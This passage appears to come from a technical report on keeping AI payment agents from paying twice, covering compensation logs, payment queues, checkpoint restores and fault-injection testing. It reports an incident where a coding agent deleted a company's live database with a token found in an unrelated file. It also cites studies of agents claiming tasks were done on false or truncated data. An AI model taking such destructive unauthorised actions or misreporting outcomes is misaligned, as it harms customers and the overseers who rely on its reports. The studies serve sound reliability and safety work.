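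The simplest solution is to have each tool record its own compensation. In the travel agent described in Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, the model decides what to book, and the tool adds the matching cancellation to a list just before making each booking. If a booking fails permanently, ordinary code runs the list in reverse without involving the model. Because the list may include a cancellation for a booking that didn't go through, Restate advises making every cancellation safe to repeat and safe to run when there is nothing to cancel.

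In some other designs, agents play a larger part in undoing steps. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to tasks that several agents share, and pairs each operation with a compensating one. A model drafts the plan and, after a person approves it, turns it into code. Models also identify the compensating operations and the inputs those operations need. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating operations in reverse order and may then make a new plan.

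*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses agents to repair cloud computing systems. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it, while an undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. If a measure of severity shows that a fix has failed, the undo agent returns the system to a safe state so the others can try something else. On two sets of repair tasks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, *STRATUS* reports at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents. Trying fixes and undoing them works when the operator controls the system, but a payment agent can't experiment this way because another company receives the money.

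### Replaying a log in reverse

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles most of the undoing instead of the model. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC works backwards through the log, calling the compensating tool for each action. Finally, it adds a report to the model's context so that the agent doesn't, for example, charge a fee for a booking that no longer exists.

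Retrying a payment or switching to another tool to avoid a rollback may be riskier than the rollback, because either can create a duplicate payment. A retry can do so if it omits the original idempotency key, and a switch from bank transfer to card can do so because the card processor can't recognise the key used for the transfer.

RAC also treats a tool with no known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because stopping for every such tool would interfere with harmless ones, such as a command that prints text. But a wire transfer may also lack a cancellation tool, and RAC would then skip it during rollback. An operator should list the compensation for every payment tool and block any that has none unless a person approves its use.

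Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent whose prompt explained how to recover, and SagaLLM. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published SagaLLM code failed when they ran it, so they tested a version they had repaired and partly rewritten. The results may therefore understate what the original design can do.

In simulated customer service, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks, 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, while SagaLLM succeeded in 97%, 98% and 100%. These rates also count correctly handing the customer to a person as a success. In the telecom tasks, RAC completed 99% of the work and SagaLLM only 2%.

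On planning tasks that listed the possible failures in advance, nearly every run succeeded, and the main differences were in time and tokens, the units of text a model processes. For one problem, SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. The paper claims that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better, or more, in speed and token use on complex problems. RAC used more tokens than SagaLLM in the telecom tasks, probably because it completed them.

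Three more problems involved failures that the instructions didn't mention. Perera and colleagues ran these with Gemini and with GPT-5.4, a stronger model from OpenAI. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

| Problem | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail temporarily | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
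| Machines fail permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Last of three flight bookings fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Last of three flight bookings fails | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flight problem is the closest to undoing payments, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC solved it in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations for the cases in which GPT-5.4 did worse. Model errors can affect RAC because, in these runs, a model identified the compensating tools and their inputs. The study tested a version with hand-written compensations on the two machine problems but not on the flight problem, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped there. With only three runs of each kind, the difference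 between RAC and SagaLLM on the flight problem could also be due to chance.

The study more clearly shows the risk of letting a model replan after every unexpected event. Without limits on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM ran ten rounds on the problem with permanent machine failures and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped without a solution. In a payment system, an unnecessary compensation could be a refund that nobody is owed.

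### Finding the way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo an action before letting the agent take it. A person first describes how reversible each tool's effects are. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR uses these descriptions and the current state of the system to derive a sequence of actions that should undo the call. It then scores each action in the sequence from 0 to 1. In the table, *w* is the person's confidence in the description, and the payment examples are illustrations.

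| Kind of action | Score | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exact inverse | *w* | Place a card hold that the merchant can release |
| Has an inverse under a condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Place a stock order that the investor can cancel until it executes |
| Has a compensation that loses something | *w* × (1 − loss) | Buy a ticket that is refundable for a fee |
| Uses something up for good | 0 | Redeem a single-use voucher |
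| Has an effect outside the system | 0 | Email a customer |

A sequence's score is the lowest score in it, and POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80. A refundable ticket with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.76, so the agent can't buy it.

Taking the lowest score ignores the length of the chain. A sequence of five actions that each score 0.9 passes with a score of 0.9, but if those scores were independent success rates, all five actions would work 59% of the time. Kang and colleagues say the score measures how recoverable an action appears from its description, and they call the derived sequence a hypothesis. POLAR also doesn't simulate the state after the action, so it can't anticipate that a recipient will have spent the money before the company tries to recover it.

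Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. They did 150 runs for each combination of model, task type and safety method, and excluded runs that ended in an error. With POLAR, average reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, it went from 0.351 to 0.462. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR than without it. The largest drop was with gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks, from 0.455 to 0.213.

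These numbers measure how POLAR affects an agent's usefulness, but not how much harm it prevents, because reward doesn't separate a refusal that stopped a costly mistake from one that stopped a correct purchase. The version tested could only approve or refuse actions. An agent that pays invoices would be nearly useless if software refused every payment it couldn't reliably reverse. POLAR can also ask the user to confirm such actions, which would suit payments better, but the paper has no comparative results for that setting.

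### Holding payments until the task is complete

Software can avoid having to undo a payment by holding it until the agent has finished the rest of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent a private copy of its files to change and puts emails, payments and other outside actions in a queue. When the agent has finished, the system checks the whole task, then either saves the changes and releases the queue or discards both.

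Checking the whole task can reveal problems that are not visible in any single step. Suppose an agent reads an email saying that a supplier has a new bank account, updates the supplier's record and prepares a payment. Each step looks routine, but together they may send the money to a fraudster. Cordon records which information led to which action, so its check can trace the new account number back to an unverified email before the payment is sent.

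Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 workflows with a hidden risk, such as a leaked password or a mass deletion. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows target the kind of risk Cordon was designed to catch, so this result doesn't show how well it would handle unfamiliar failures. Cordon raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when the approver accepted every request.

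Cordon also restored the agent's files correctly in all 15 rollback tests, taking a median of about four milliseconds. This result doesn't show that Cordon can recover payments. Once Cordon has released a payment, it can only keep the evidence for an audit or a compensating action. If the software crashes after sending a payment, Cordon doesn't resend it unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

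*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) queues only the actions it can't undo. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately because it can cancel them later. It holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is final, and would hold a bank transfer the same way. Meanwhile, the agent receives a reply that the action is queued.

Atomix also handles agents that share an account. Suppose an account holds 15,000 euros, and two agents each see that balance and queue a payment of 12,400 euros. After the first payment, the second agent's balance is out of date. If the account is set up as a shared resource, Atomix cancels the second payment and has the agent try again with the new balance. In 100 simulated runs with four agents changing the same retail order, Atomix let through no conflicting changes, while locking the order only during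 each call let through almost five per run.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared queuing with compensation by having agents prepare messages for tasks that then failed. The table shows how many of the 500 messages still went out.

| Method | Messages sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
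| Restart from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

The saga did badly because no later action can unsend a message. Two older methods also let none through, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The wrongly labelled messages show that Atomix is safe only if its settings are correct. If a developer labels wire transfers as reversible, Atomix sends them immediately.

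In a separate test of recovery from failed calls, Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks and made 30% of its tool calls fail, far more than an operator should expect. With Atomix, 57% of the tasks were finished without duplicates or leftover effects. Restarting from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, and the other methods ranged from 0% to 7%. The main advantage of Atomix over a checkpoint is therefore that it held back messages that a restarted agent sent.

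A queue can't make several payments succeed or fail together. Suppose Atomix approves five supplier payments and starts sending them one by one. If the third bank permanently rejects its order, the first two suppliers have already been paid. Atomix then stops and records which payments went out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software built on top of the banks' systems can prevent this partial result, because the banks would have to agree to complete all the payments or none.

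### When a later step needs the payment

Holding a payment back until the agent has finished the task doesn't work if the task can't be finished without the payment. Suppose the American supplier issues a collection code only after it has received the money, and the trucking company won't accept a booking without the code. The agent can't book the truck, so the task stays unfinished and the payment stays in the queue. The reply confirming that the payment is queued contains no bank reference or collection code. An agent that mistakes "queued" for "paid" may tell the supplier that the money is on its way when the software could still cancel the payment.

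The company can reduce this risk by splitting the task in two, so that the agent discovers most problems before the payment is made. The agent first does everything that it can check or cancel, such as confirming the price and provisionally reserving a truck. The software then checks this work and releases the payment. In the second part, the agent collects the code and confirms the truck. If that fails, the company still has to ask for a refund, because the payment has already gone through.

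If the company pays by card and the supplier will issue the code once the payment is authorised, the agent can book the truck before the supplier captures the payment. If the booking fails, the supplier can release the hold and nobody needs a refund. An ordinary bank transfer has no authorisation stage, so a company that pays by transfer should put the payment as late in the task as the supplier allows.

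## Restoring a saved agent without repeating its actions

After a crash, a company may not want its agent to restart a long task from the beginning. If the software around the agent has saved checkpoints, the company can restore one and let the agent continue from there. But restoring a checkpoint, like any rollback, doesn't change the bank's records, so the agent may repeat a payment it made after that checkpoint.

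### What a checkpoint contains

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve checkpoint systems for agents, five of them closely. The five save different things, but none can save or restore the bank's records. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation, the intermediate results and the agent's position in its workflow, but not its files. Hermes and Cline, two ready-made agents, save the files in the working folder. E2B, a service that runs agents on isolated cloud machines, saves the whole machine, including its memory and running programs.

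Suppose the invoice agent's account holds 40,000 euros. The finance manager approves the payment of 12,400 euros, and the software saves a checkpoint at 14:31. The agent pays at 14:32, but the software crashes before saving another checkpoint. When the company restores the checkpoint, the agent's records show a valid approval, an open invoice and a balance of 40,000 euros. These records were correct at 14:31, but the account now holds 27,600 euros. The agent pays the invoice again, which leaves 15,200 euros.

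An idempotency key prevents a second payment only if it survives the restore, either in the checkpoint or in the action ledger.

If the software saves a checkpoint immediately after each payment, a crash in the short gap between the two can still make the restored agent pay twice. If it saves the checkpoint before the payment, with the invoice already marked as paid, the restored agent may never pay. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows, always interrupting the agent between the action and the checkpoint. The restored agent repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first. These results show that changing the order isn't enough, although they don't show how often such failures occur in practice, because every interruption was timed to fall in the gap. An action ledger handles the gap better because it records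 which payments were sent but not confirmed, so the software can ask the bank about them.

### Five ways a restore can go wrong

Paying twice is one of five failures that Wu and colleagues describe. In each case, the software restores the checkpoint correctly, but the agent continues from facts that could not all have been true at once in an uninterrupted run.

A checkpoint has incomplete internal state when it leaves out something the agent needs. Suppose the agent corrects a supplier's account number in a file and notes in the conversation that it has verified the number. The checkpoint saves the conversation but not the file. After a crash, the software rebuilds the file from an old template with the wrong number. The agent reads in the conversation that the number was verified, so it sends the money to the wrong account.

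An inconsistent checkpoint contains the file and the conversation from different moments. If the agent removes a duplicate invoice from a payment batch and then records that the batch is clean, a restore might combine the later conversation with the earlier batch. The agent would then send the duplicate without checking again. Cline lets users restore the files and the task history separately, while Hermes restores the chosen files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation.

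External state can also change after the checkpoint. The finance manager might withdraw an approval at 14:40, but the state of an agent restored to 14:31 would still show it. Vague wording in the saved state adds to the problem. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in agents' saved state that depended on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". A note that "the current balance covers this invoice" may be false an hour later, so the software should save the balance and the time it was read, then check both the balance and the approval again before paying.

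Unbound replay occurs when a restored model makes a decision again and nothing ties the new decision to the checks made for the old one. Suppose a manager approved a bank transfer to one supplier, but the restored agent chooses another. If the approval doesn't name the payee and amount, the agent can use it for the wrong payment. Repeated restores can also weaken a random check, because an invoice that failed a spot check might pass on the next attempt if the check samples different items.

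An unrecorded external effect is a change in the outside world that remains after a restore has removed it from the agent's records. One example is the double payment of 12,400 euros, which Wu and colleagues produced in LangGraph with a workflow that made a payment and fetched the receipt in a single step. LangGraph saved its state only when the step finished, so when the receipt service failed, the restored agent paid again under the same approval. Putting the payment in its own step would shorten the time between paying and saving, but a failure during that time could still cause a second payment.

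To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of the five systems, using the model DeepSeek-v4. They restored a random checkpoint from each run and looked for differences that could affect the task. The table shows the share of runs with each failure.

| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
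|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | Under 1% |

Saving the whole machine eliminated the two failures of internal state, but half of the E2B runs still diverged when replayed. The systems saved checkpoints at different moments, so the table doesn't rank their security. The high percentages also include any difference that could have changed the task's outcome, even if it did no harm. The last column probably understates the risk for payments, because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments and changed nothing outside them.

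### What agent software promises

Software documentation does not reliably show which steps a restored agent will repeat. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared the promises made about several agent toolkits with how the toolkits behaved. CrewAI promises in its documentation that a restore will not rerun completed work, but version 1.15.2 reran completed steps that had outside effects. LlamaIndex openly tells developers using Workflows to make the work before a pause safe to repeat.

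LangGraph 1.2.9 reused the results of completed tasks when an agent resumed after a pause for human approval, but after a crash it reran a completed task whose result it had already saved. A developer who tested only the approval pause could wrongly conclude that a restored agent would not repeat payments.

Khan's main tests used ordinary code in place of a language model, so a better model would not have prevented these repeats. Khan is an independent researcher who has not yet published the test code, and newer versions of the software may behave differently. An operator should crash and restore the version it uses before connecting it to a bank.

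### Approvals that work twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes two hazards of restoring an agent, action replay and authority resurrection. In action replay, the agent repeats an action but words the request differently, so the receiving system doesn't recognise it as a repeat. In authority resurrection, an approval the agent has already used becomes available again.

They tested both hazards with simulated services and Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Qwen3-32B. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The sample is small, and the result is unsurprising because the agent generated a new random reference for each transfer instead of reusing a saved one.

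The approval tests involved a single-use permission to delete one customer's data. When the service checked only the permission's digital signature, the restored agent was able to reuse the permission for another customer in both attempts. The service rejected every reuse when it also kept a list of used permissions. For the invoice, the company should likewise record that the finance manager's approval has been used, and keep that record in a database that the restore doesn't affect.

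Even that record can fail if two copies of the agent use the approval at the same moment. Khan paused a LangGraph workflow for approval and had several processes resume it simultaneously. In 36 of 40 test settings, the approved action ran the maximum possible number of times, and in the other four it ran at least 93% of that number. Two servers restarting after an outage could therefore pay 24,800 euros on one approval for 12,400. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it does anything else, so only one can continue.

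LangGraph also mishandled a changed answer. Khan resumed a paused workflow by answering yes, then returned to the same checkpoint and answered no. The software saved the second answer but acted on the first. If a manager approved a payment and then went back to refuse it, the workflow could still proceed as if the payment were approved.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called replay-or-fork. Software between the agent and its tools would log every irreversible call. After a restore, a small model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent again asked to pay invoice 2207 but worded the payment reference differently, the software would return the bank's recorded reply instead of sending the payment again. If the amount or supplier had changed, the software would block the payment, show the agent the earlier one and require it to start a separate branch of work with its own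 identifier. If the call relied on an approval that had already been used, the software would warn the agent before the attempt.

A separate branch shows that a changed payment is a new decision, but the first 12,400 euros have already left the account. The branch should therefore start from the real balance and include the earlier payment in its records. If the software crashed before the bank's reply arrived, there would be no reply to return, and the company would have to reconcile the payment first.

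Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or evaluated the remedy, and they acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge one or be deceived. For invoices, ordinary code could compare the supplier, invoice number and amount exactly. They surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of problems such as repeated tool calls for every one, but the survey doesn't show how often these problems occur.

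### Restoring the conversation and files together

Returning to an earlier checkpoint can help an agent when the software restores everything the agent has changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the conversation and the working folder together at every decision the model makes. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what went wrong. The software restores the conversation and folder from that checkpoint and adds the summary to the conversation. It reuses the logged results of earlier tool calls instead of running them again.

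On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only continue from its current state and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| No summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

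An agent performed worse when its conversation was rolled back without its files than when nothing was rolled back. A payment agent is likely to have the same problem, because restoring it never changes the bank's records. Zhuang and colleagues say that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. A payment agent's restored conversation therefore needs to include the reconciled balance and payment status as well as the model's summary.

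The gain may also be smaller elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82-task benchmark themselves, and after each failed submission the agent received a message identifying the first unmet requirement. An agent paying invoices usually gets no such hint. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In a test starting from 50 runs that had already failed repeatedly, it recovered 30%, compared with 8% for agents that simply kept going.

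Restoring the agent also doesn't help if it then follows the same bad plan. Wang and colleagues had a model annotate 95 failed runs. According to those annotations, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

A company can restore its ledger and checkpoints only if the agent hasn't destroyed them. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder describes the incident in a post republished on a text-sharing site (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's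 hosting provider.

The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the company's ordinary backups there too, so the deletion erased both. The most recent remaining backup was three months old.

PocketOS restored that old copy to get its customers working again. Its newer customers then had no accounts in the database, but the payment processor Stripe was still billing them. This is a real case of external mismatch, which Crane expected to take weeks to reconcile.

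Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway later recovered the missing data, which took 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the provider keeps separate disaster backups off-site. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted data at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Crane says that Railway offered no narrower permissions for the token, while Abdelwahab says that it did but that its website didn't make the choice clear.

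A customer can't count on a provider's disaster backups. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer that a deletion through the same interface was immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted data from inside a database, and Railway told them the PocketOS recovery was a different case.

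Crane's agent could use any credential it could find, whatever its task was. A payment company should therefore keep copies of its ledger in a separate account and store that account's credentials where the agent can't read them. The agent's software needs permission to add entries to the ledger, but not to change or delete them.

The company should also practise restoring these copies, because the procedure can have side effects. According to Railway's documentation, restoring one backup removes any newer ones, so an operator who picks the wrong date could lose a better copy. Before letting the agent pay anyone, the company has to compare the restored ledger with every bank transaction since the backup.

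## Testing recovery by injecting faults

Lost replies and badly timed crashes are rare in ordinary operation, so a company has to cause them deliberately to test recovery, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from tools that corrupted processor and memory state to network emulators that lose, delay or duplicate real traffic. Chaos engineering applies it to production systems to check that they tolerate realistic failures. A company should first test a payment agent in a test environment, where a double payment costs nothing.

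### Where to introduce a fault

A tester can interfere with the invoice agent in at least six places:

| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Model reply | A list of ten invoices to pay arrives with only the first three |
| Tool reply | The balance check returns an old figure |
| Network | The order or the bank's reply gets lost, or arrives twice |
| Process | The agent's software stops between two steps |
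| Log | The disk refuses a ledger entry |
| Outside system | The test bank executes the order an hour late |

If several agents share the work, the tester can also disturb the messages between them.

The point where a fault is injected determines which failures a test can reproduce. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) gives the sequence for a reply lost after a payment: the outside system accepts the request, starts work, makes the change and generates a response, which is then lost. A simpler injector returns a timeout message without passing the request on. The agent sees much the same thing in both cases, but in the simpler test no payment has been made, so paying again is always right. An operator that runs only the simpler test could approve an agent that pays twice whenever the reply to a completed payment is lost.

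The tester also has to confirm that each fault occurred, because otherwise a run with no fault could count as a successful recovery. An agent may finish, or fail for another reason, before it reaches the step the tester meant to disturb. Zhou and colleagues compare the message an agent sent with the one that arrived, and exclude runs that ended before the fault could take effect.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

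In the plan below, the test account starts with 40,000 euros and the agent has to pay the 12,400-euro invoice. The test bank accepts idempotency keys except where noted in the table. A separate program, which the agent can't access, reads the test bank's books at the end of each run.

| Fault | Moment of injection | Correct recovery | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash before the bank pays | After the ledger records the dispatch, before the order reaches the bank | Resend the order with its original key | One payment, invoice closed |
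| Crash after the bank pays | After the debit, before the software saves the reply | Find the payment at the bank and close the invoice | One payment, with a final ledger entry |
| Late payment | The agent's call times out and the bank pays later | Resend with the original key; without a key, block the invoice and alert a person | One payment, counted after the last delayed order has arrived |
| Double delivery | The network copies the order on its way to the bank | The bank ignores the copy; without a key, reconciliation finds the duplicate and the company asks for the money back | Number of payments, time until detection |
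| Stale balance | After the payment, the next balance check still returns 40,000 euros | Compare the figure with the ledger and hold a new 30,000-euro invoice | Orders that exceed the real balance of 27,600 euros |
| Failed log write before payment | The disk refuses the dispatch entry | Send nothing and alert a person | No payment |
| Failed log write after payment | The disk refuses the entry for the bank's reply | Stop new orders and reconcile this one | One payment, no new orders until reconciliation |
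| Failure during a refund | The supplier's system refunds a duplicate, but its confirmation gets lost | Look up the refund, or repeat the request with the refund's own key | Exactly one refund |

For the late payment, the tester can use the delays from Li's benchmark, which runs on a simulated clock, so the tester doesn't have to wait up to two hours for each result. The tester must do the final count after the delayed order has executed, because a check at 30 minutes would miss a duplicate that appears after an hour.

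The refund test needs the same care as the payment test. If a supplier refunded a duplicate payment twice, it would return all 24,800 euros, leaving the company with an unpaid invoice that its ledger shows as settled.

Testers should inject each fault at several slightly different moments, because testing only one can miss a problem. When Xu made evidence writes fail at four different steps, the record survived all 25 failures at one step but was lost in all 75 at the other three.

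Every invoice also needs a matching run without a fault, as in Sah and colleagues' study and in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark of 275 runs. The test software should hide any label that marks a reply as artificial, since an agent that sees the label might behave differently.

### What to measure

Five measures cover the main ways in which recovery can fail:

- **Duplicate effects:** the share of runs in which the bank made more payments than the task called for.
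- **Unaccounted effects:** the share of runs in which the bank made a payment that has no final entry in the ledger. The tester should separately count the opposite error, in which the ledger shows a completed payment that the bank never made.
- **Recovery success:** the share of runs that reached the correct final state without help from a person.
- **Time to a safe state:** the time from the fault until no further unintended payment can leave the account and the company knows which payments are still uncertain.
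- **Truthful final report:** the share of runs in which the agent's closing message matched the bank's books, or said that the outcome was unknown when the available records could not settle it.

Tests should report safe handovers alongside recovery success. An agent that blocks the invoice and calls a person has not recovered on its own, but that is a far better result than paying twice. *Callability Is Not Operability* distinguishes seven outcomes, including completed, safely escalated, unsafely committed and unresolved, based on the outside system's saved state regardless of what the agent last reported. It counts both false successes and false failures. Falsely reporting that the invoice is unpaid can be just as costly as a false success, because someone may then pay it again by hand.

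The measured time to reach a safe state depends heavily on when timing starts. Xu timed only successful recoveries, starting when recovery began, and found medians of 1.09 seconds on Windows and 0.28 seconds on Linux. A company also needs to count the time before anyone notices the crash, which may be much longer. Runs that never reach a safe state must stay in the results, because leaving them out would make a system that fails more often look faster.

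No single measure is enough. An agent that refuses every payment makes no duplicates, so the operator should report both the results from the runs with injected faults and the number of invoices the agent paid in the normal runs.

### How agents perform under injected faults

Agents usually recover from an error message when retrying is the right response. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), which is dated January 2025 but appeared in January 2026, tested this on 20 small tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Software checked the final state of each simulated system. The 1,280 runs used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two kinds of agent. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and tool calls, while Reflexion agents also review their own failures. In the runs with faults, about 15% to 20% of tool calls went wrong.

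The ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67.3%). With so few faults, this gap could be due to chance. When Gupta tested the types of fault separately, agents completed 79 of 80 runs with timeouts (98.75%) and 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.75%), where a service refuses requests because the client has sent too many.

The high score for timeouts is no evidence that these agents would avoid double payments, because Gupta's injector returned the timeout message without running the tool. Retrying was therefore always safe, and an agent that retried every timed-out payment without checking whether it had gone through could do well on this test.

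Lasting faults did much more damage in a test of tools that use the MCP standard. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector, software that sits between an agent and its tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, they had a model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. About 91% of the faults in this mix were permanent, meaning they recurred on every matching call, and 71% were explicit error messages.

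They then gave 25 tasks to two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three different agent programs. Each combination of task, model and program ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three times with faults. This made 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults.

Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score, as assigned by another model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, since retrying cannot fix a tool that fails every time. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96). It finished 91.1% of the runs that had injected faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, though the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

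Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance", but their evidence is limited because both models belong to one family and the intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest effect of scale in either direction. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent. The injector also produced error messages and dropped requests without contacting the tool. The study therefore has little bearing on a brief timeout after a completed payment.

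In 55 of the 450 runs with scheduled faults, no fault occurred. Without these runs, the score fell by 67% instead of 60%. In 17 of the 55, the agent made no tool calls but still gave a plausible answer. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its use of tools. An invoice agent that reported a balance from memory could similarly pass a test if the tester graded only its answer.

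Faults that produce no error message can be worse than crashes. The testing tool AgentChaos changes the model's replies before they reach the agent. Its 65 settings include server errors, timeouts, empty replies and replies cut to 30% of their length, and these faults can occur once, in bursts or on every call. The project's own web page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, reports tests of five agent systems with four models on seven benchmarks, including programming and mathematics.

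With Claude Sonnet 4.5, injected faults lowered the success rate on a set of programming problems by an average of 48.6 percentage points for MapCoder, which passes work down a fixed chain of agents. AutoGen, whose agents work by talking to each other, lost 19.4 points. Shortened replies did the most damage. Agents noticed crashes and retried, but a shortened reply looked valid, so agents used it in later steps. Automatic diagnosis identified this fault only 4.3% of the time. Similarly, an invoice agent that received only three of ten invoices could pay those three and report the whole batch as finished.

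Other tests also found that agents handle bad data worse than visible errors. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those with faulty data. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of communication between agents, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate sign, and the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. These results make the stale balance one of the most important rows in the test plan, even though it causes no crash.

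Researchers disagree about how much a better model helps agent systems withstand faults. In AgentChaos's tests, MapCoder always lost the most performance, but a system in which agents debate each other had the second-largest loss with Claude and the smallest of the four systems with GPT-5.2. These results contradict the paper's claim that the ranking of systems was identical with all four models, which is its basis for concluding that architecture determines robustness.

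Zhou and colleagues have stronger evidence that design matters. In matched tests, switching to a flat arrangement of agents rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed cases, while switching the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. The flat arrangement helped mainly when the missing evidence could still reach the deciding agent by another route. Li's results fit this pattern, since the choice of model mattered mainly when a simple lookup could settle the outcome. A company should therefore give its recovery software a separate connection to the bank's records, then test what happens when that connection fails too.

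### Whether the agent could have known

When an agent acts on false information, the tester needs to know whether the agent had seen more accurate information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 1,191 runs with faults, using five models on simulated retail and airline tasks. It included only cases where the agent could have found evidence against the false information before using it.

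One injected fault resembles a bank accepting a payment order but never executing it. The agent asked an airline's system to change a reservation, and the system reported success but left the reservation unchanged. An agent could discover the problem by reading the reservation again.

In the main set of 141 runs with this fault, agents treated the false report as true in 101, for example by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. He and colleagues then checked when each of those agents first saw the unchanged reservation:

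| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the false report | 17 |
| Only after it had used the false report | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Of the 101 agents, 44 eventually saw the contrary evidence, but only 17 saw it in time. A tester who concluded that all 101 had ignored the evidence would be wrong about the 84 that did not see it in time.

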